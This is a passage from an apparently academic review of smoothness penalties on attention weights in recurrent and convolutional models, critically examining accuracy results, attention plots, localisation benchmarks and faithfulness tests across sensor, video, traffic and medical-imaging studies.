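The most direct precedent is from Zeng and colleagues, who trained an LSTM with 128 hidden units to classify short windows of readings from body-worn sensors. Their temporal attention scores each hidden state by comparing it with the last one. Their sensor attention gives each sensor a weight at every timestep, based on the current readings and the previous weights, and multiplies the readings by these weights before they enter the LSTM.

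A total variation penalty on temporal attention penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring timesteps. On sensor attention, it penalises changes in each sensor's weight from one timestep to the next, which discourages switching between sensors. A constant preference for one accelerometer incurs no penalty, however strong it is.

Zeng and colleagues used three public datasets. PAMAP2 records nine people performing 12 everyday and sporting activities. Daphnet Gait records ten people with Parkinson's disease, and the task is to detect freezing of gait, when a patient struggles to start a movement such as walking. Skoda records the arm gestures of one worker at a car factory's quality checkpoint. The table gives the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

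| Model | PAMAP2 | Daphnet Gait | Skoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 0.755 | 0.668 | 0.904 |
| Temporal attention | 0.805 | 0.791 | 0.924 |
| Temporal attention with penalty | 0.863 | 0.822 | 0.938 |
| Sensor attention | 0.738 | 0.670 | 0.900 |
| Sensor attention with penalty | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.880 |
| Both mechanisms with both penalties | 0.900 | 0.837 | 0.890 |

The penalty on temporal attention raised the score on all three datasets. On PAMAP2 it added 0.058, slightly more than the attention mechanism had added to the plain LSTM. On Daphnet it added 0.030, about a quarter of what the mechanism had added. The penalty on sensor attention raised the score on PAMAP2 and Daphnet but lowered it on Skoda from 0.900 to 0.880. Zeng and colleagues suggest that recognising arm gestures in car assembly depends on how several sensors interact, so a model that keeps its attention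 on one sensor may do worse.

The combined model has the best scores on PAMAP2 and Daphnet, but Zeng and colleagues give no result for combining both mechanisms without penalties, so how much the penalties contributed is unknown. Their only significance test (p < 0.01) compares penalised temporal attention with the LSTM without attention, so the difference it tests includes the effect of attention itself. The test data for PAMAP2 and Daphnet each come from one person, and successive PAMAP2 windows overlap by 78%, so the test sets contain far less independent evidence than their number of windows suggests. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know whether a gain as small as the 0.014 on Skoda is real.

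### The attention plots

Zeng and colleagues also plotted temporal attention for two other PAMAP2 windows. In the first, the person walks throughout. Ordinary attention highlights a hidden state close to the end, while penalised attention covers a continuous stretch towards the end, with less weight on timesteps 20 to 40, where the ankle signal is flat. In the second, the person runs only in the last half of the window. Ordinary attention is heaviest at the end but also puts some weight in the middle, while penalised attention rises gradually from timestep 80.

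A person would also mark the second half of the running window, so that map looks right. The all-walking window is more revealing because both models attend mostly to its end, even though the evidence fills the whole window. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent structure, which makes late hidden states more informative than early ones. The total variation penalty also favours a block of attention that touches the end of the sequence. Since the recurrent structure and the penalty both push the weights toward the end, their effects cannot be separated in the plot.

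By a rough calculation, the penalty can strongly shape such a map. In the half-walking window, ordinary attention had one spike inside the window and another on the last timestep. If the two shared the weight equally, total variation would be 1.5, compared with about 0.02 for an even run over timesteps 0 to 43. At a penalty strength of 0.1, which Zeng and colleagues chose for temporal attention, moving from the spikes to the run lowers the loss by about 0.15, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.80 to 0.93. Training could therefore favour the sensible-looking map even if the early hidden states were no more useful for the prediction.

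Another plot shows the attention weights on the sensors during walking. With and without the penalty, the model put high weight on the ankle and arm sensors, but only the unpenalised model kept shifting weight between them.

Zeng and colleagues did not report the total variation of any model's weights, results at other penalty strengths, or a test of faithfulness. They propose analysing gradients in future work to measure each timestep's contribution, because an LSTM accumulates information. They also acknowledge that ordinary and penalised attention sometimes disagree, as in the half-walking window, and that this needs more analysis.

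### Fatigue scores and video captions

*Fatigue Assessment using ECG and Actigraphy Sensors* applies the same idea to a much slower signal. Nine people wore a heart monitor and an activity watch and rated their fatigue from 0 to 10 four times a day. Each position in a sequence summarises five minutes of data, and a sequence covers up to six hours. With both sensors, the mean absolute error was 1.96 points for a plain LSTM, 1.75 with attention and 1.39 with penalised attention. The penalty reduced the error from 1.62 to 1.43 with the heart monitor alone, and from 2.32 to 2.23 with the activity watch alone. Both single-sensor reductions are smaller than the standard deviations over five cross-validation folds, which range from 0.25 to 0.37.

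The correlation between the penalised model's predictions and reported fatigue fell from 0.81 to 0.63 when the model was tested on people absent from its training data. The paper gives no such result for unpenalised attention, so the benefit of the penalty may not carry over to new people. Preprocessing also drops five-minute periods with unusable readings, so the penalty pulls together the weights of neighbouring entries that may be far apart in time. The paper acknowledges that the sequences may not be strictly continuous but assumes that adjacent entries are still somewhat consistent. A plot of one sequence with gaps shows smoother weights under the penalty.

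The penalty made much less difference in a video captioning system. *Memory-Attended Recurrent Network for Video Captioning* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to write a caption one word at a time. For each word, the system computes attention weights over the video's frames, and the penalty is their total variation across adjacent frames. With the penalty, CIDEr, which scores captions against ones written by people, rose from 46.8 to 47.1 on a dataset of 10,000 clips and from 91.7 to 92.2 on one of 1,970. Pei and colleagues call this a small margin. The system's memory component had added 1.1 and 1.8 points.

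Unlike the sensor models, the captioning system applies its attention weights to features that a convolutional network extracted from each frame separately, not to the hidden states of a recurrent network. A large weight on a frame therefore cannot reflect information carried over from earlier frames. This would have made the system good for studying whether smoothing improves explanations, but Pei and colleagues judged the penalty only by caption scores. They also asked 30 people to compare captions from the full system with captions from its basic decoder. The full system won on 43.3% of the samples and lost on 33.3%, but this comparison did not evaluate attention or isolate the effect of the penalty.

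Goyal and colleagues, who smooth attention by changing its formula rather than adding a penalty, plot the attention weights for one video. The video opens on a dark stage, and singers appear at around 15 seconds. The baseline put high weight on that moment. The smoothed model spread its attention much more evenly and classified the video correctly, which they attribute to it capturing the singing. However, nearly uniform attention is close to a plain average of the hidden states, so the example may show only that averaging works well when the activity fills most of the video.

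### Attention that moves between vehicles

Two studies of traffic prediction apply smoothness to attention across road users. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Smooth Attention Prior for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, trained LSTMs to predict where vehicles will go next. At each timestep, every vehicle has a set of attention weights over the other vehicles. If $\theta^t_{ij}$ is the weight that vehicle $i$ gives to vehicle $j$ at time $t$, the penalty is

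$$\Omega(\theta) = \sum_{t}\sum_{i} \sqrt{\sum_{j} \big(\theta^t_{ij} - \theta^{t-1}_{ij}\big)^2}$$

As with sensor attention, this penalty restricts changes in the weights over time, not differences between neighbours within one set. Cao and colleagues justify it with cognitive science research suggesting that people move their attention slowly when they do so deliberately. The formula does not match this reasoning exactly, because the penalty for shifting all the weight from one vehicle to another is $\sqrt{2}$ whether the shift happens in one step or in equal steps over a second. It therefore discourages frequent switching more than fast switching.

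In one simulated scene, two cars in neighbouring lanes try to swap places while 20 other cars drive straight without influencing them. Cao and colleagues compared their model with a version lacking the penalty, a version with equal attention to all vehicles, and a version given the correct attention, in which the two main cars always attend fully to each other. The penalised model had lower errors than the unpenalised and equal-attention versions and roughly matched the version given the correct attention. Its advantage over the unpenalised version was larger with 13 training trajectories than with 130.

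Equal attention never changes over time, so its penalty is zero. The penalised model did better than equal attention, so flattening alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The correct attention is also constant in this scene, which makes the simulation unusually favourable to the penalty. But constant attention has zero penalty whichever vehicle it falls on, so the penalty cannot distinguish the right vehicle from the wrong one. Any preference for the right vehicle must come from the prediction error.

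The attention plots do not isolate the penalty's effect either, because they compare the penalised model with an earlier system, Social Attention, that lacks both the penalty and a loss term for errors that build up over a predicted sequence. The penalised model gives more weight to the correct vehicle, but this could be due to the penalty or the loss term. The reported p-values have the same limitation.

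*Smooth-Trajectron++* (Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov, 2023) adds the same penalty to a stronger trajectory predictor, Trajectron++, and reports results for five penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. The model assigns attention weights to types of interaction, such as pedestrian with pedestrian, rather than to individual road users. The table shows the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions after four seconds on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore.

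| Penalty strength | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reproduced Trajectron++) | 0.886 | 3.868 |
| 0.01 | 0.855 | 3.546 |
| 0.1 | 0.842 | 3.496 |
| 0.5 | 0.857 | 3.560 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 3.507 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 3.539 |

Every penalised model has a lower error than the baseline, but for vehicles the strength of the penalty makes little difference. The weakest penalty reduces the error by 0.32 metres, and making it a thousand times stronger changes the error by only 0.007 metres. If smoother attention caused the gain, a stronger penalty should have a clearer effect, unless the weakest one had already removed nearly all movement in the weights. The total variation at each strength would show whether it had, but Westerhout and colleagues do not report it. They also give no spread over repeated runs on this dataset, so an unusually poor baseline run could also explain the gain.

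Westerhout and colleagues could not reproduce the baseline results with the public code. The original Trajectron++ paper reported errors of 0.62 metres for pedestrians and 2.20 metres for vehicles. The gap between the reported and reproduced vehicle errors, about 1.7 metres, is unexplained and more than four times the largest gain from the penalty. On highD, a dataset of traffic on German motorways, they found no consistent benefit from the penalty. They suggest that when nearly all the road users are cars, there are few types of interaction for attention to weight.

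### PhysAttNet

Smoothness penalties are also used outside recurrent networks. Saadallah and colleagues tested PhysAttNet, their convolutional forecaster with a squared-difference penalty, by predicting the forces on a milling tool 10 milliseconds ahead. They also used it to predict the gamma-ray flux of 13 blazars six months ahead from 24 months of observations. Blazars are galaxies whose jets point almost directly at Earth and sometimes flare in gamma rays. The researchers report the root mean squared error and a weighted version that gives more weight to errors during force peaks and flares.

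| Model | Milling | Milling, weighted | Blazars (×10⁻⁸) | Blazars, weighted (×10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network without attention | 0.772 | 0.833 | 8.65 | 9.83 |
| PhysAttNet | 0.758 | 0.765 | 8.19 | 9.79 |
| Transformer | 0.729 | 0.737 | 9.53 | 10.7 |

PhysAttNet improves on the plain convolutional network in all four columns. On blazars it has the lowest error of the ten models tested, though the standard deviations, around 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, are many times larger than its lead over the next best model. Saadallah and colleagues describe the improvement on blazars as particularly clear under the weighted measure, but the weighted error is only 0.4% lower than the plain network's, while the ordinary error is 5.3% lower.

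The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothness. The plain network lacks both the attention mechanism and all the penalties, and Saadallah and colleagues do not test PhysAttNet without only the smoothness term. Their sparsity term has no effect, as the previous section explained. The bell-shaped targets of their alignment term are already smooth, so the model might have produced smooth attention without the smoothness term.

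The alignment term also weakens the evidence from the attention plot, which shows PhysAttNet concentrating on flares while the plain network spreads its attention widely. Training rewarded PhysAttNet for placing weight on peaks, so the plot mainly confirms that this reward worked. The plot also shows "attention" for the plain network, which has no attention mechanism.

Saadallah and colleagues warn that their penalties may not suit abrupt events, such as the sudden onset of vibration in a milling tool (chatter) or the irregular flares of blazars. They propose allowing local discontinuities or combining attention with a method that detects sudden changes. If a forecaster relies on the moment when chatter begins, a faithful attention map should have a sharp edge there, but a penalty on squared differences discourages such edges. A total variation penalty would be better suited to a single sharp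 edge.

### What accuracy and pictures can establish

The table below covers only models trained with a penalty.

| Work | What the weights cover | Penalty strengths reported | Accuracy with the penalty, compared with the same model without it | Evidence about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Timesteps (LSTM) | 0.1 | F1 higher by 0.014 to 0.058 | Plots of three windows |
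| *Fatigue Assessment using ECG and Actigraphy Sensors* | Five-minute periods (LSTM) | Not given | Error lower by 0.09 to 0.36 points | Plot of one sequence |
| Pei and colleagues | Video frames (GRU) | Not given | CIDEr higher by 0.3 and 0.5 | No comparison |
| Cao and colleagues | Other vehicles (LSTM) | 0.01 | Lower error in simulated and real traffic | Plots against a different model |
| Westerhout and colleagues | Types of interaction (LSTM) | 0.01 to 10 | Lower error on nuScenes, mixed on highD | No comparison |
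| Saadallah and colleagues | Time (convolutional) | Not given | Not tested | Plot of one flux series |

None of these works reports how smooth the weights were, so even the claim that the penalty smooths attention in trained recurrent networks is supported only by the mathematics and a few pictures.

The accuracy results suggest that a moderate penalty on temporal attention rarely harms predictions from continuous signals, but they do not show why. Any constraint can reduce overfitting when data are scarce, which fits the larger advantage Cao and colleagues found with fewer trajectories. The penalty may also help by flattening the weights towards a plain average, or by changing the LSTM through the gradients that flow back into it. A useful control would apply the same penalty to randomly paired positions instead of adjacent ones. If accuracy rose just as much, smoothness between neighbours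 could not be the reason.

Even if smoothness did improve a model's performance, that would not show that its attention weights explain it better, because a classifier can become more accurate while its weights remain a poor guide to the inputs it uses. Likewise, the lower score on Skoda does not show that the penalised sensor weights are less faithful than the unpenalised ones.

A plot can show that two models distribute their attention differently on one input, and it can reveal a suspicious pattern, such as the concentration on the end of a window that contains only walking. But the researchers chose which inputs to plot, and a good match between the dark region and the visible activity is evidence only of plausibility. With almost no extra work, the same weights could be used to compute total variation and the effective number of positions, averaged over the whole test set and several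 training runs. These averages would allow a better comparison, showing whether the penalty had gathered attention into groups of adjacent positions or only flattened it.

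## Tests where the important positions are known in advance

An attention plot is hard to judge when nobody knows which positions mattered. Some researchers therefore build data in which only certain positions determine the answer. Others use real data in which experts have labelled every position. They train the model only on the label of the whole input and keep the position labels for testing. Both groups can then score how closely the attention weights match the important positions. The models in this section are mostly transformers and convolutional networks, so how far the results apply to an LSTM depends on what each model's attention weights multiply.

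### Making sure the model uses the planted evidence

A model may ignore an informative marker added to the data, so adding one does not by itself establish which positions the model uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre whose X-ray images carry a timestamp. A model could detect cancer from the timestamp or from the tissue, and high accuracy would not reveal which. They therefore reassign the labels at random, which makes the original content useless for prediction, and then add a marker to the images of one class. A model that still predicts far better than chance must be using the marker or its absence. If positive images have a marker at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model may check only the top edge for both classes. The correct region therefore includes every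 place where a marker could appear.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on bird photographs altered in this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. SHAP was better at locating the altered regions than the other attribution methods, but on average it placed only 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. An attention map's agreement with SHAP is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the map is right.

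Accurate models can also put attention weight on the wrong items. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) trained attention networks on unordered sets of 250 items, labelling each set but not its items. They scored attention by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important item gets more weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is chance. On their simplest task, every model built with the best settings classified all the validation sets correctly. Yet for one choice of settings, the AUROC of attention differed by 0.74 between the best and worst training runs.

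### Synthetic spectra with three peaks

Raghavan and colleagues tested SPEAR on 500 synthetic spectra, each with three bell-shaped peaks and random noise. The height of each peak varied between 0.5 and 2, and the model had to predict the height of the third peak. The model was a transformer, which lets every position collect information from all the others before attention combines the hidden states. One version used ordinary attention, and the other used SPEAR's total variation penalty and learned temperature.

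Ordinary attention covered all three peaks, but SHAP attributed the same model's predictions almost entirely to the third. Regularised attention formed a continuous region across the third peak, which matched the SHAP attributions. Both models predicted the height about equally well.

Raghavan and colleagues conclude that ordinary attention did not reflect what the model relied on. Another possible explanation is that both maps are correct, but about different things. SHAP scores the inputs, while attention weights apply to hidden states, and a hidden state at the first peak may contain the height of the third. The same ambiguity arises in an LSTM. Regularised attention would still be the more useful map for a reader who wants to know which part of the spectrum mattered, if its agreement with SHAP holds up.

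The two versions differ in both the penalty and the temperature, so the comparison does not show that smoothness produced this agreement. Total variation by itself does not favour the third peak over the first, and a lower temperature could have concentrated attention on the third peak without any smoothing. The published maps are averages over many spectra, so they look smoother than the individual maps. Raghavan and colleagues report no localisation score or spread over repeated runs.

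Prediction error was lowest at intermediate strengths of the smoothness and temperature penalties. Attention fluctuated sharply from one position to the next without regularisation, while too much smoothing spread it beyond the relevant peak and raised the error. The best strength therefore depends on how wide the relevant peak is, which researchers usually do not know in advance.

### Diffraction patterns from real films

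Raghavan and colleagues then used X-ray diffraction patterns from a thin film whose composition varies across a wafer. The first task was to predict the position of the second peak in each pattern. They chose this peak because it is not the strongest, so a model that attends only to strong signals would miss it. In the ordinary model, attention and SHAP values both spread over nearly all the peaks, roughly in proportion to their intensity. In the regularised model, both concentrated on the second peak.

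The shift in SHAP values suggests that the penalties changed which parts of the pattern the model uses, not just its attention weights. But attention and SHAP already broadly agreed in the unregularised model, so this experiment provides little evidence that regularisation made attention more faithful.

The ordinary model's attention was not necessarily in the wrong place, either. Raghavan and colleagues point out that many peaks shift together when the composition changes, so a model can work out the position of one peak from the others. Knowing the target therefore does not establish which evidence the model needs. Moving the second peak independently would remove this alternative, much as reassigning the labels does for Zhou and colleagues' images.

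In the second task, predicting thermal conductivity, the important positions are not known in advance. Regularised attention emphasised a different peak, whose position had a correlation of only 0.32 with conductivity. This led Raghavan and colleagues to re-examine their earlier structural analysis, where they found a pattern they had missed. The attention map was useful for generating a hypothesis, which is a lower standard than faithfulness.

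### Detecting haemorrhages in brain scans

A head CT scan is a stack of images called slices. Labelling a whole scan for haemorrhage takes much less work than labelling every slice, so researchers train on scan labels alone, an approach called multiple-instance learning. *Smooth Attention for Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Wu, Castro-Macías and colleagues, 2023) uses a convolutional network to process each slice separately, then applies attention over the slices. Each attention weight therefore multiplies information from only one slice, which makes the attention map easier to interpret than an LSTM's.

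Their penalty applies to the scores before the softmax:

$$\Omega(e) = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (e_t - e_{t-1})^2$$

The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their weights, so this penalty depends on relative differences. A change from a weight of 0.001 to 0.01 is penalized as much as a change from 0.05 to 0.5. The gradient also lacks the factor $\alpha_t$ that makes penalties on the weights themselves ineffective when one position holds almost all the weight.

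The researchers trained and tuned the models on 1,000 scans, tested them on 150, and averaged the results over five runs. The table compares ordinary attention with attention trained at the best penalty strength, which gave the penalty and the prediction error equal coefficients in the loss.

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Smoothed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Scans: accuracy | 0.740 | 0.813 |
| Scans: F1 | 0.719 | 0.806 |
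| Scans: AUROC | 0.829 | 0.879 |
| Slices: precision | 0.623 | 0.732 |
| Slices: recall | 0.543 | 0.608 |
| Slices: F1 | 0.579 | 0.686 |

Slice accuracy also rose, from 0.751 to 0.834, but these figures are hard to interpret. Only 806 of the 5,254 test slices show a haemorrhage, so calling every slice normal would give an accuracy of 0.847. The reported precision and recall also imply an accuracy of about 0.91 over the whole test set. F1 is more informative because it does not count the many slices correctly called normal.

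The slice scores also depend on how well the model classifies whole scans. Wu and colleagues flag a slice if its weight exceeds $1/T$, the weight it would have under uniform attention, but only when the model classifies the scan as positive. Otherwise they count every slice in the scan as negative. Better scan classification can therefore improve the slice scores even if the attention weights are no better at identifying positive slices.

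As with SPEAR, an intermediate strength worked best. Slice F1 was 0.584 when the penalty's coefficient was one ninth of the prediction error's, 0.686 when they were equal and 0.598 when it was nine times as large. Plots of three scans show that smoothing helped by removing isolated jumps in the weights above or below the threshold. A haemorrhage usually extends over several slices, so an isolated jump is probably an error. The same penalty would tend to remove a correct detection if a lesion appeared on only one slice.

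### Later results on smoothed attention

*Sm* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) moved the smoothing into the network. Its operator replaces a set of values with new ones that are close to the originals but have smaller squared differences between neighbours. In its simplest form, with closeness and smoothness weighted equally, it turns 0, 1, 0 into 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. The "early" version smooths the vectors that describe the slices or image patches before attention combines them, and the "late" version smooths the attention scores directly.

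The researchers measured both smoothness and localisation for the same models, unlike the training comparisons in the previous section. Roughness in the table is a normalised sum of squared differences between neighbouring scores, and localisation is AUROC against the hidden labels. The two pathology collections contain microscope images of tissue, divided into patches.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Early smoothing | Late smoothing |
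|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain CT | Roughness | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| | Localisation | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.811 |
| Prostate biopsies | Roughness | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.082 |
| | Localisation | 0.768 | 0.799 | 0.802 |
| Breast cancer metastases | Roughness | 0.419 | 0.395 | 0.321 |
| | Localisation | 0.819 | 0.960 | 0.819 |

On the CT scans, smoothing cut roughness by more than half and left localisation almost unchanged. On the metastasis images, late smoothing produced the smoothest attention but did not improve localisation. Early smoothing improved localisation greatly, though it reduced roughness only slightly. Smoother attention therefore did not reliably localise better. Early smoothing may help because it mixes information from neighbouring patches into each patch's vector, but this mixing also makes the weights harder to interpret, as it does in an LSTM.

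*Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) uses the penalty on scores again, but weakens it between neighbours whose image features differ, to avoid smoothing across the edge of a lesion. On the CT scans, the version closest to the 2023 method raised scan-level AUROC from 0.879 to 0.902. Scan-level AUROC measures how well whole scans are classified, so this gain does not show whether protecting the edges improved localisation.

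Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, planted a signal in three adjacent items out of 15 to 45 and calculated the best possible classifier. With 10,000 training examples, a model with the smoothing operator came within 0.014 of that classifier's AUROC, while models that treated the items separately fell at least 0.04 short. Smoothing therefore helps a model classify when the evidence is contiguous and each item alone is ambiguous.

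*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) tests attention on 21,744 CT scans, in which haemorrhages span 12 adjacent slices on average. It includes a baseline that ignores the image and always weights slices along a bell-shaped curve centred on the middle slice.

| Measure on slices | Ordinary attention | Smoothed attention | Centred curve |
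|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.736 | 0.831 | 0.850 |
| Share of attention on haemorrhage slices | 0.547 | 0.509 | 0.701 |

Smoothing improved the ranking of the slices considerably, but it did not increase the share of attention on the right ones. The centred curve did better on both measures, because haemorrhages tend to appear near the middle of the scan. Researchers therefore need to compare a localisation score with a fixed map of typical positions as well as with chance. The same applies to sensor windows cut so that the activity is usually in the same place.

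### Locating actions in video

The model in *Interpretable Spatio-temporal Attention for Video Action Recognition* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) is closer to a recurrent model with attention. A convolutional network extracts features from each frame, and a spatial mask multiplies them by values between 0 and 1. Temporal attention then combines the masked frames and passes the result to a convolutional LSTM, which keeps the spatial layout in its memory. The temporal weights apply to frames before they enter the LSTM, so a high weight refers to that frame's content, although the LSTM's previous hidden state helps determine the weight.

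The training loss includes the mask's total variation across rows and columns, a term that increases its contrast, and a term intended to give the temporal weights a single peak:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T-1} \max\big(0,\; \alpha_{t-1}\alpha_{t+1} - \alpha_t^2\big)$$

This term is large when a weight is low compared with both of its neighbours. Two spikes of 0.5 with one empty frame between them give a penalty of 0.25, but with two or more empty frames the penalty is almost zero, because every product includes a weight close to zero. The term therefore discourages narrow gaps but does little to prevent two distant peaks.

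Meng and colleagues trained their model on action labels alone and compared the attended regions with hand-marked boxes and time intervals. A prediction counted as correct if its overlap with the marked region, as a fraction of the total area or time covered by both, reached a set threshold. For time intervals, average precision was 70.0% at a threshold of 0.1 and 17.9% at 0.5, compared with 44.4% and 13.7% for an earlier method that also learned from action labels. The model often found roughly the right part of the video but seldom its exact boundaries.

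Removing the total variation term lowered classification accuracy from 53.1% to 52.0% on one dataset and from 87.1% to 85.9% on another. Removing the single-peak term had a similar effect. Meng and colleagues did not report localisation without these terms, so the good localisation could come from the attention mechanism or the image features instead. They also removed videos with more than one label from the localisation data, which excluded many of the cases where a preference for a single peak is most likely to fail.

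### When the decisive steps are isolated

Diffraction peaks, haemorrhages and most filmed actions occupy continuous regions, so smoothness was a reasonable assumption in all these tasks. Success on them is weak evidence that a smoothness penalty would work on data in which separate moments determine the answer, such as two brief faults in a machine's sensor record.

Suppose a sequence has nine readings and the target is the sum of readings 4 and 6. The other readings are noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. For simplicity, let each hidden state be the reading itself, and let the output layer rescale the context vector so that readings 4 and 6 each have a coefficient of 1. Attention weights of 0.5 on each of these two readings predict the target perfectly, but their total variation is 2, which adds 0.2 to the loss at a penalty strength of 0.1.

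The total loss is lowest when the weights are about 0.17 on each of readings 4, 5 and 6 and 0.08 on each of the other six. The squared prediction error rises from 0 to 0.022, but the penalty falls to 0.019, so the total loss drops from 0.20 to about 0.04. The heat map now shows one event lasting three readings instead of two separate events, and the weight on reading 5 also exceeds Wu and colleagues' threshold of $1/T$. This mistake is hard to detect from the model's accuracy, because the model still explains 94% of the variation in the target if the decisive readings vary evenly between 0.5 and 2.

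Moving the decisive readings farther apart changes the error but does not remove it. If they are readings 3 and 8 out of ten, the best weights have two peaks of about 0.15 each and 0.09 everywhere else, so about 70% of the attention falls on irrelevant readings.

In this example the smoothed map is faithful to the smoothed model, because each weight is proportional to the effect of its reading on the output. The model does add in reading 5, so the map accurately describes a model that the penalty has made worse. An LSTM could behave differently, because its hidden state at reading 5 may retain information about reading 4. The network could then give reading 5 a high weight with little loss of accuracy, even if the value of reading 5 had no effect on the output.

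Haab and colleagues' results suggest that tasks with two kinds of evidence are difficult even without a smoothness penalty. On their simplest data, the average AUROC of attention was 0.75 when one kind of important item was enough for a positive label, but 0.59 when the set had to contain two kinds. The same change lowered it from 0.80 to 0.69 on images of handwritten digits but barely affected it on measurements of single cells. A test of smoothness penalties should therefore include separated events and vary the gap between them.

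### Why a correct location does not prove faithfulness

In the CT benchmark, the centred curve had a higher AUROC for locating haemorrhages than any learned attention, but it gives no information about how any model reached its output. A penalty could improve localisation in a similar way, by pushing attention towards the typical shape of the evidence.

The weights may also matter little to the prediction. In the same benchmark, averaging the slices equally gave a scan-level AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.919 for ordinary attention and 0.925 for smoothed attention. If a model predicts almost as well with equal weights, high attention on the right slices does not show that its output depends on those weights.

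Even reassigning the labels does not show which hidden state supplied the information to the output. If an LSTM reads a planted event at step 40 and carries it forward to step 60, attention at step 60 would fail the localisation test even if the prediction depended entirely on that hidden state, while attention at step 40 would pass even if the hidden state there contributed little. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that attention weights seemed to be a better guide to importance when the network had not mixed in context from other positions before the attention layer. The CT models that process each slice separately meet this condition, but LSTMs do not. A localisation test on an LSTM therefore has to be combined with interventions that change the inputs or the weights and measure the effect on the output.

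## Tests of whether attention weights are faithful in recurrent models

Most interventions of this kind come from research on text classifiers, where three papers from 2019 reached different conclusions about what a recurrent network's attention weights explain. None used a smoothness penalty, but their experiments measured how strongly a model's output depends on its attention weights. A penalty can change the weights most freely when that dependence is weak.

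### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, they should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They trained BiLSTMs with attention on seven text classification datasets and on question answering and textual entailment. For each test input, they computed Kendall's rank correlation between the attention weights and two other measures of each word's importance, which were gradients calculated with the attention weights held fixed and the change in the output when that word alone was left out. For comparison, they trained a simpler model with attention in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

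The table gives average correlations for some of the datasets. SST and IMDb contain film reviews, 20 Newsgroups contains posts about baseball or hockey, and Diabetes and Anemia contain hospital discharge summaries. Cells with two figures give one for each class.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving words out | Word-by-word model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
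| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN news questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.4 means two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs. At 0.1 they agree on 55%, hardly better than chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise and lower these figures. But that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, and those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. The encoder appears to be the cause, since the word-by-word model's attention agreed well with gradients on the same texts. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes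 for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports the same contrast between a BiLSTM and a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) also call the correlation experiments convincing, although their paper, *Attention is not not Explanation*, is the main reply to Jain and Wallace.

Rank correlation is a poor way to compare smoothed attention with ordinary attention. If a penalty gives five adjacent positions nearly equal weights, tiny differences determine the order of the ten pairs they form. The correlation may then fall even if those are exactly the right positions. Summing the weights and the attributions over short blocks before ranking them would avoid this.

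### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of trained models 100 times for each input, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and took the median change in the output. For the hostile film review with heavy attention on "waste", the median change was 0.006. The output also barely changed for many other inputs, including some where a single word had held most of the weight.

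In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original weights while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many inputs, the divergence came close to this maximum. In the "waste" review, the search moved most of the attention to the word "was", and the output stayed at 0.01.

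Positive cases in the Diabetes data were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the search found only alternatives similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words almost always indicate diabetes, so the prediction changes sharply when the model stops attending to them.

### Erasing the states with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set a lower bar. They asked only whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to the layers above, whatever words those states represent. They set one attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recomputed the output. The effect on the context vector is easy to work out. If the erased hidden state $h$ has weight $\alpha$, and $r$ is the weighted average of the other states, then

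$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,r, \qquad z_{\text{erased}} = r, \qquad z_{\text{erased}} - z = \alpha\,(r - h)$$

An erasure can therefore have little effect either because the weight is small or because the erased state resembles the average of the rest.

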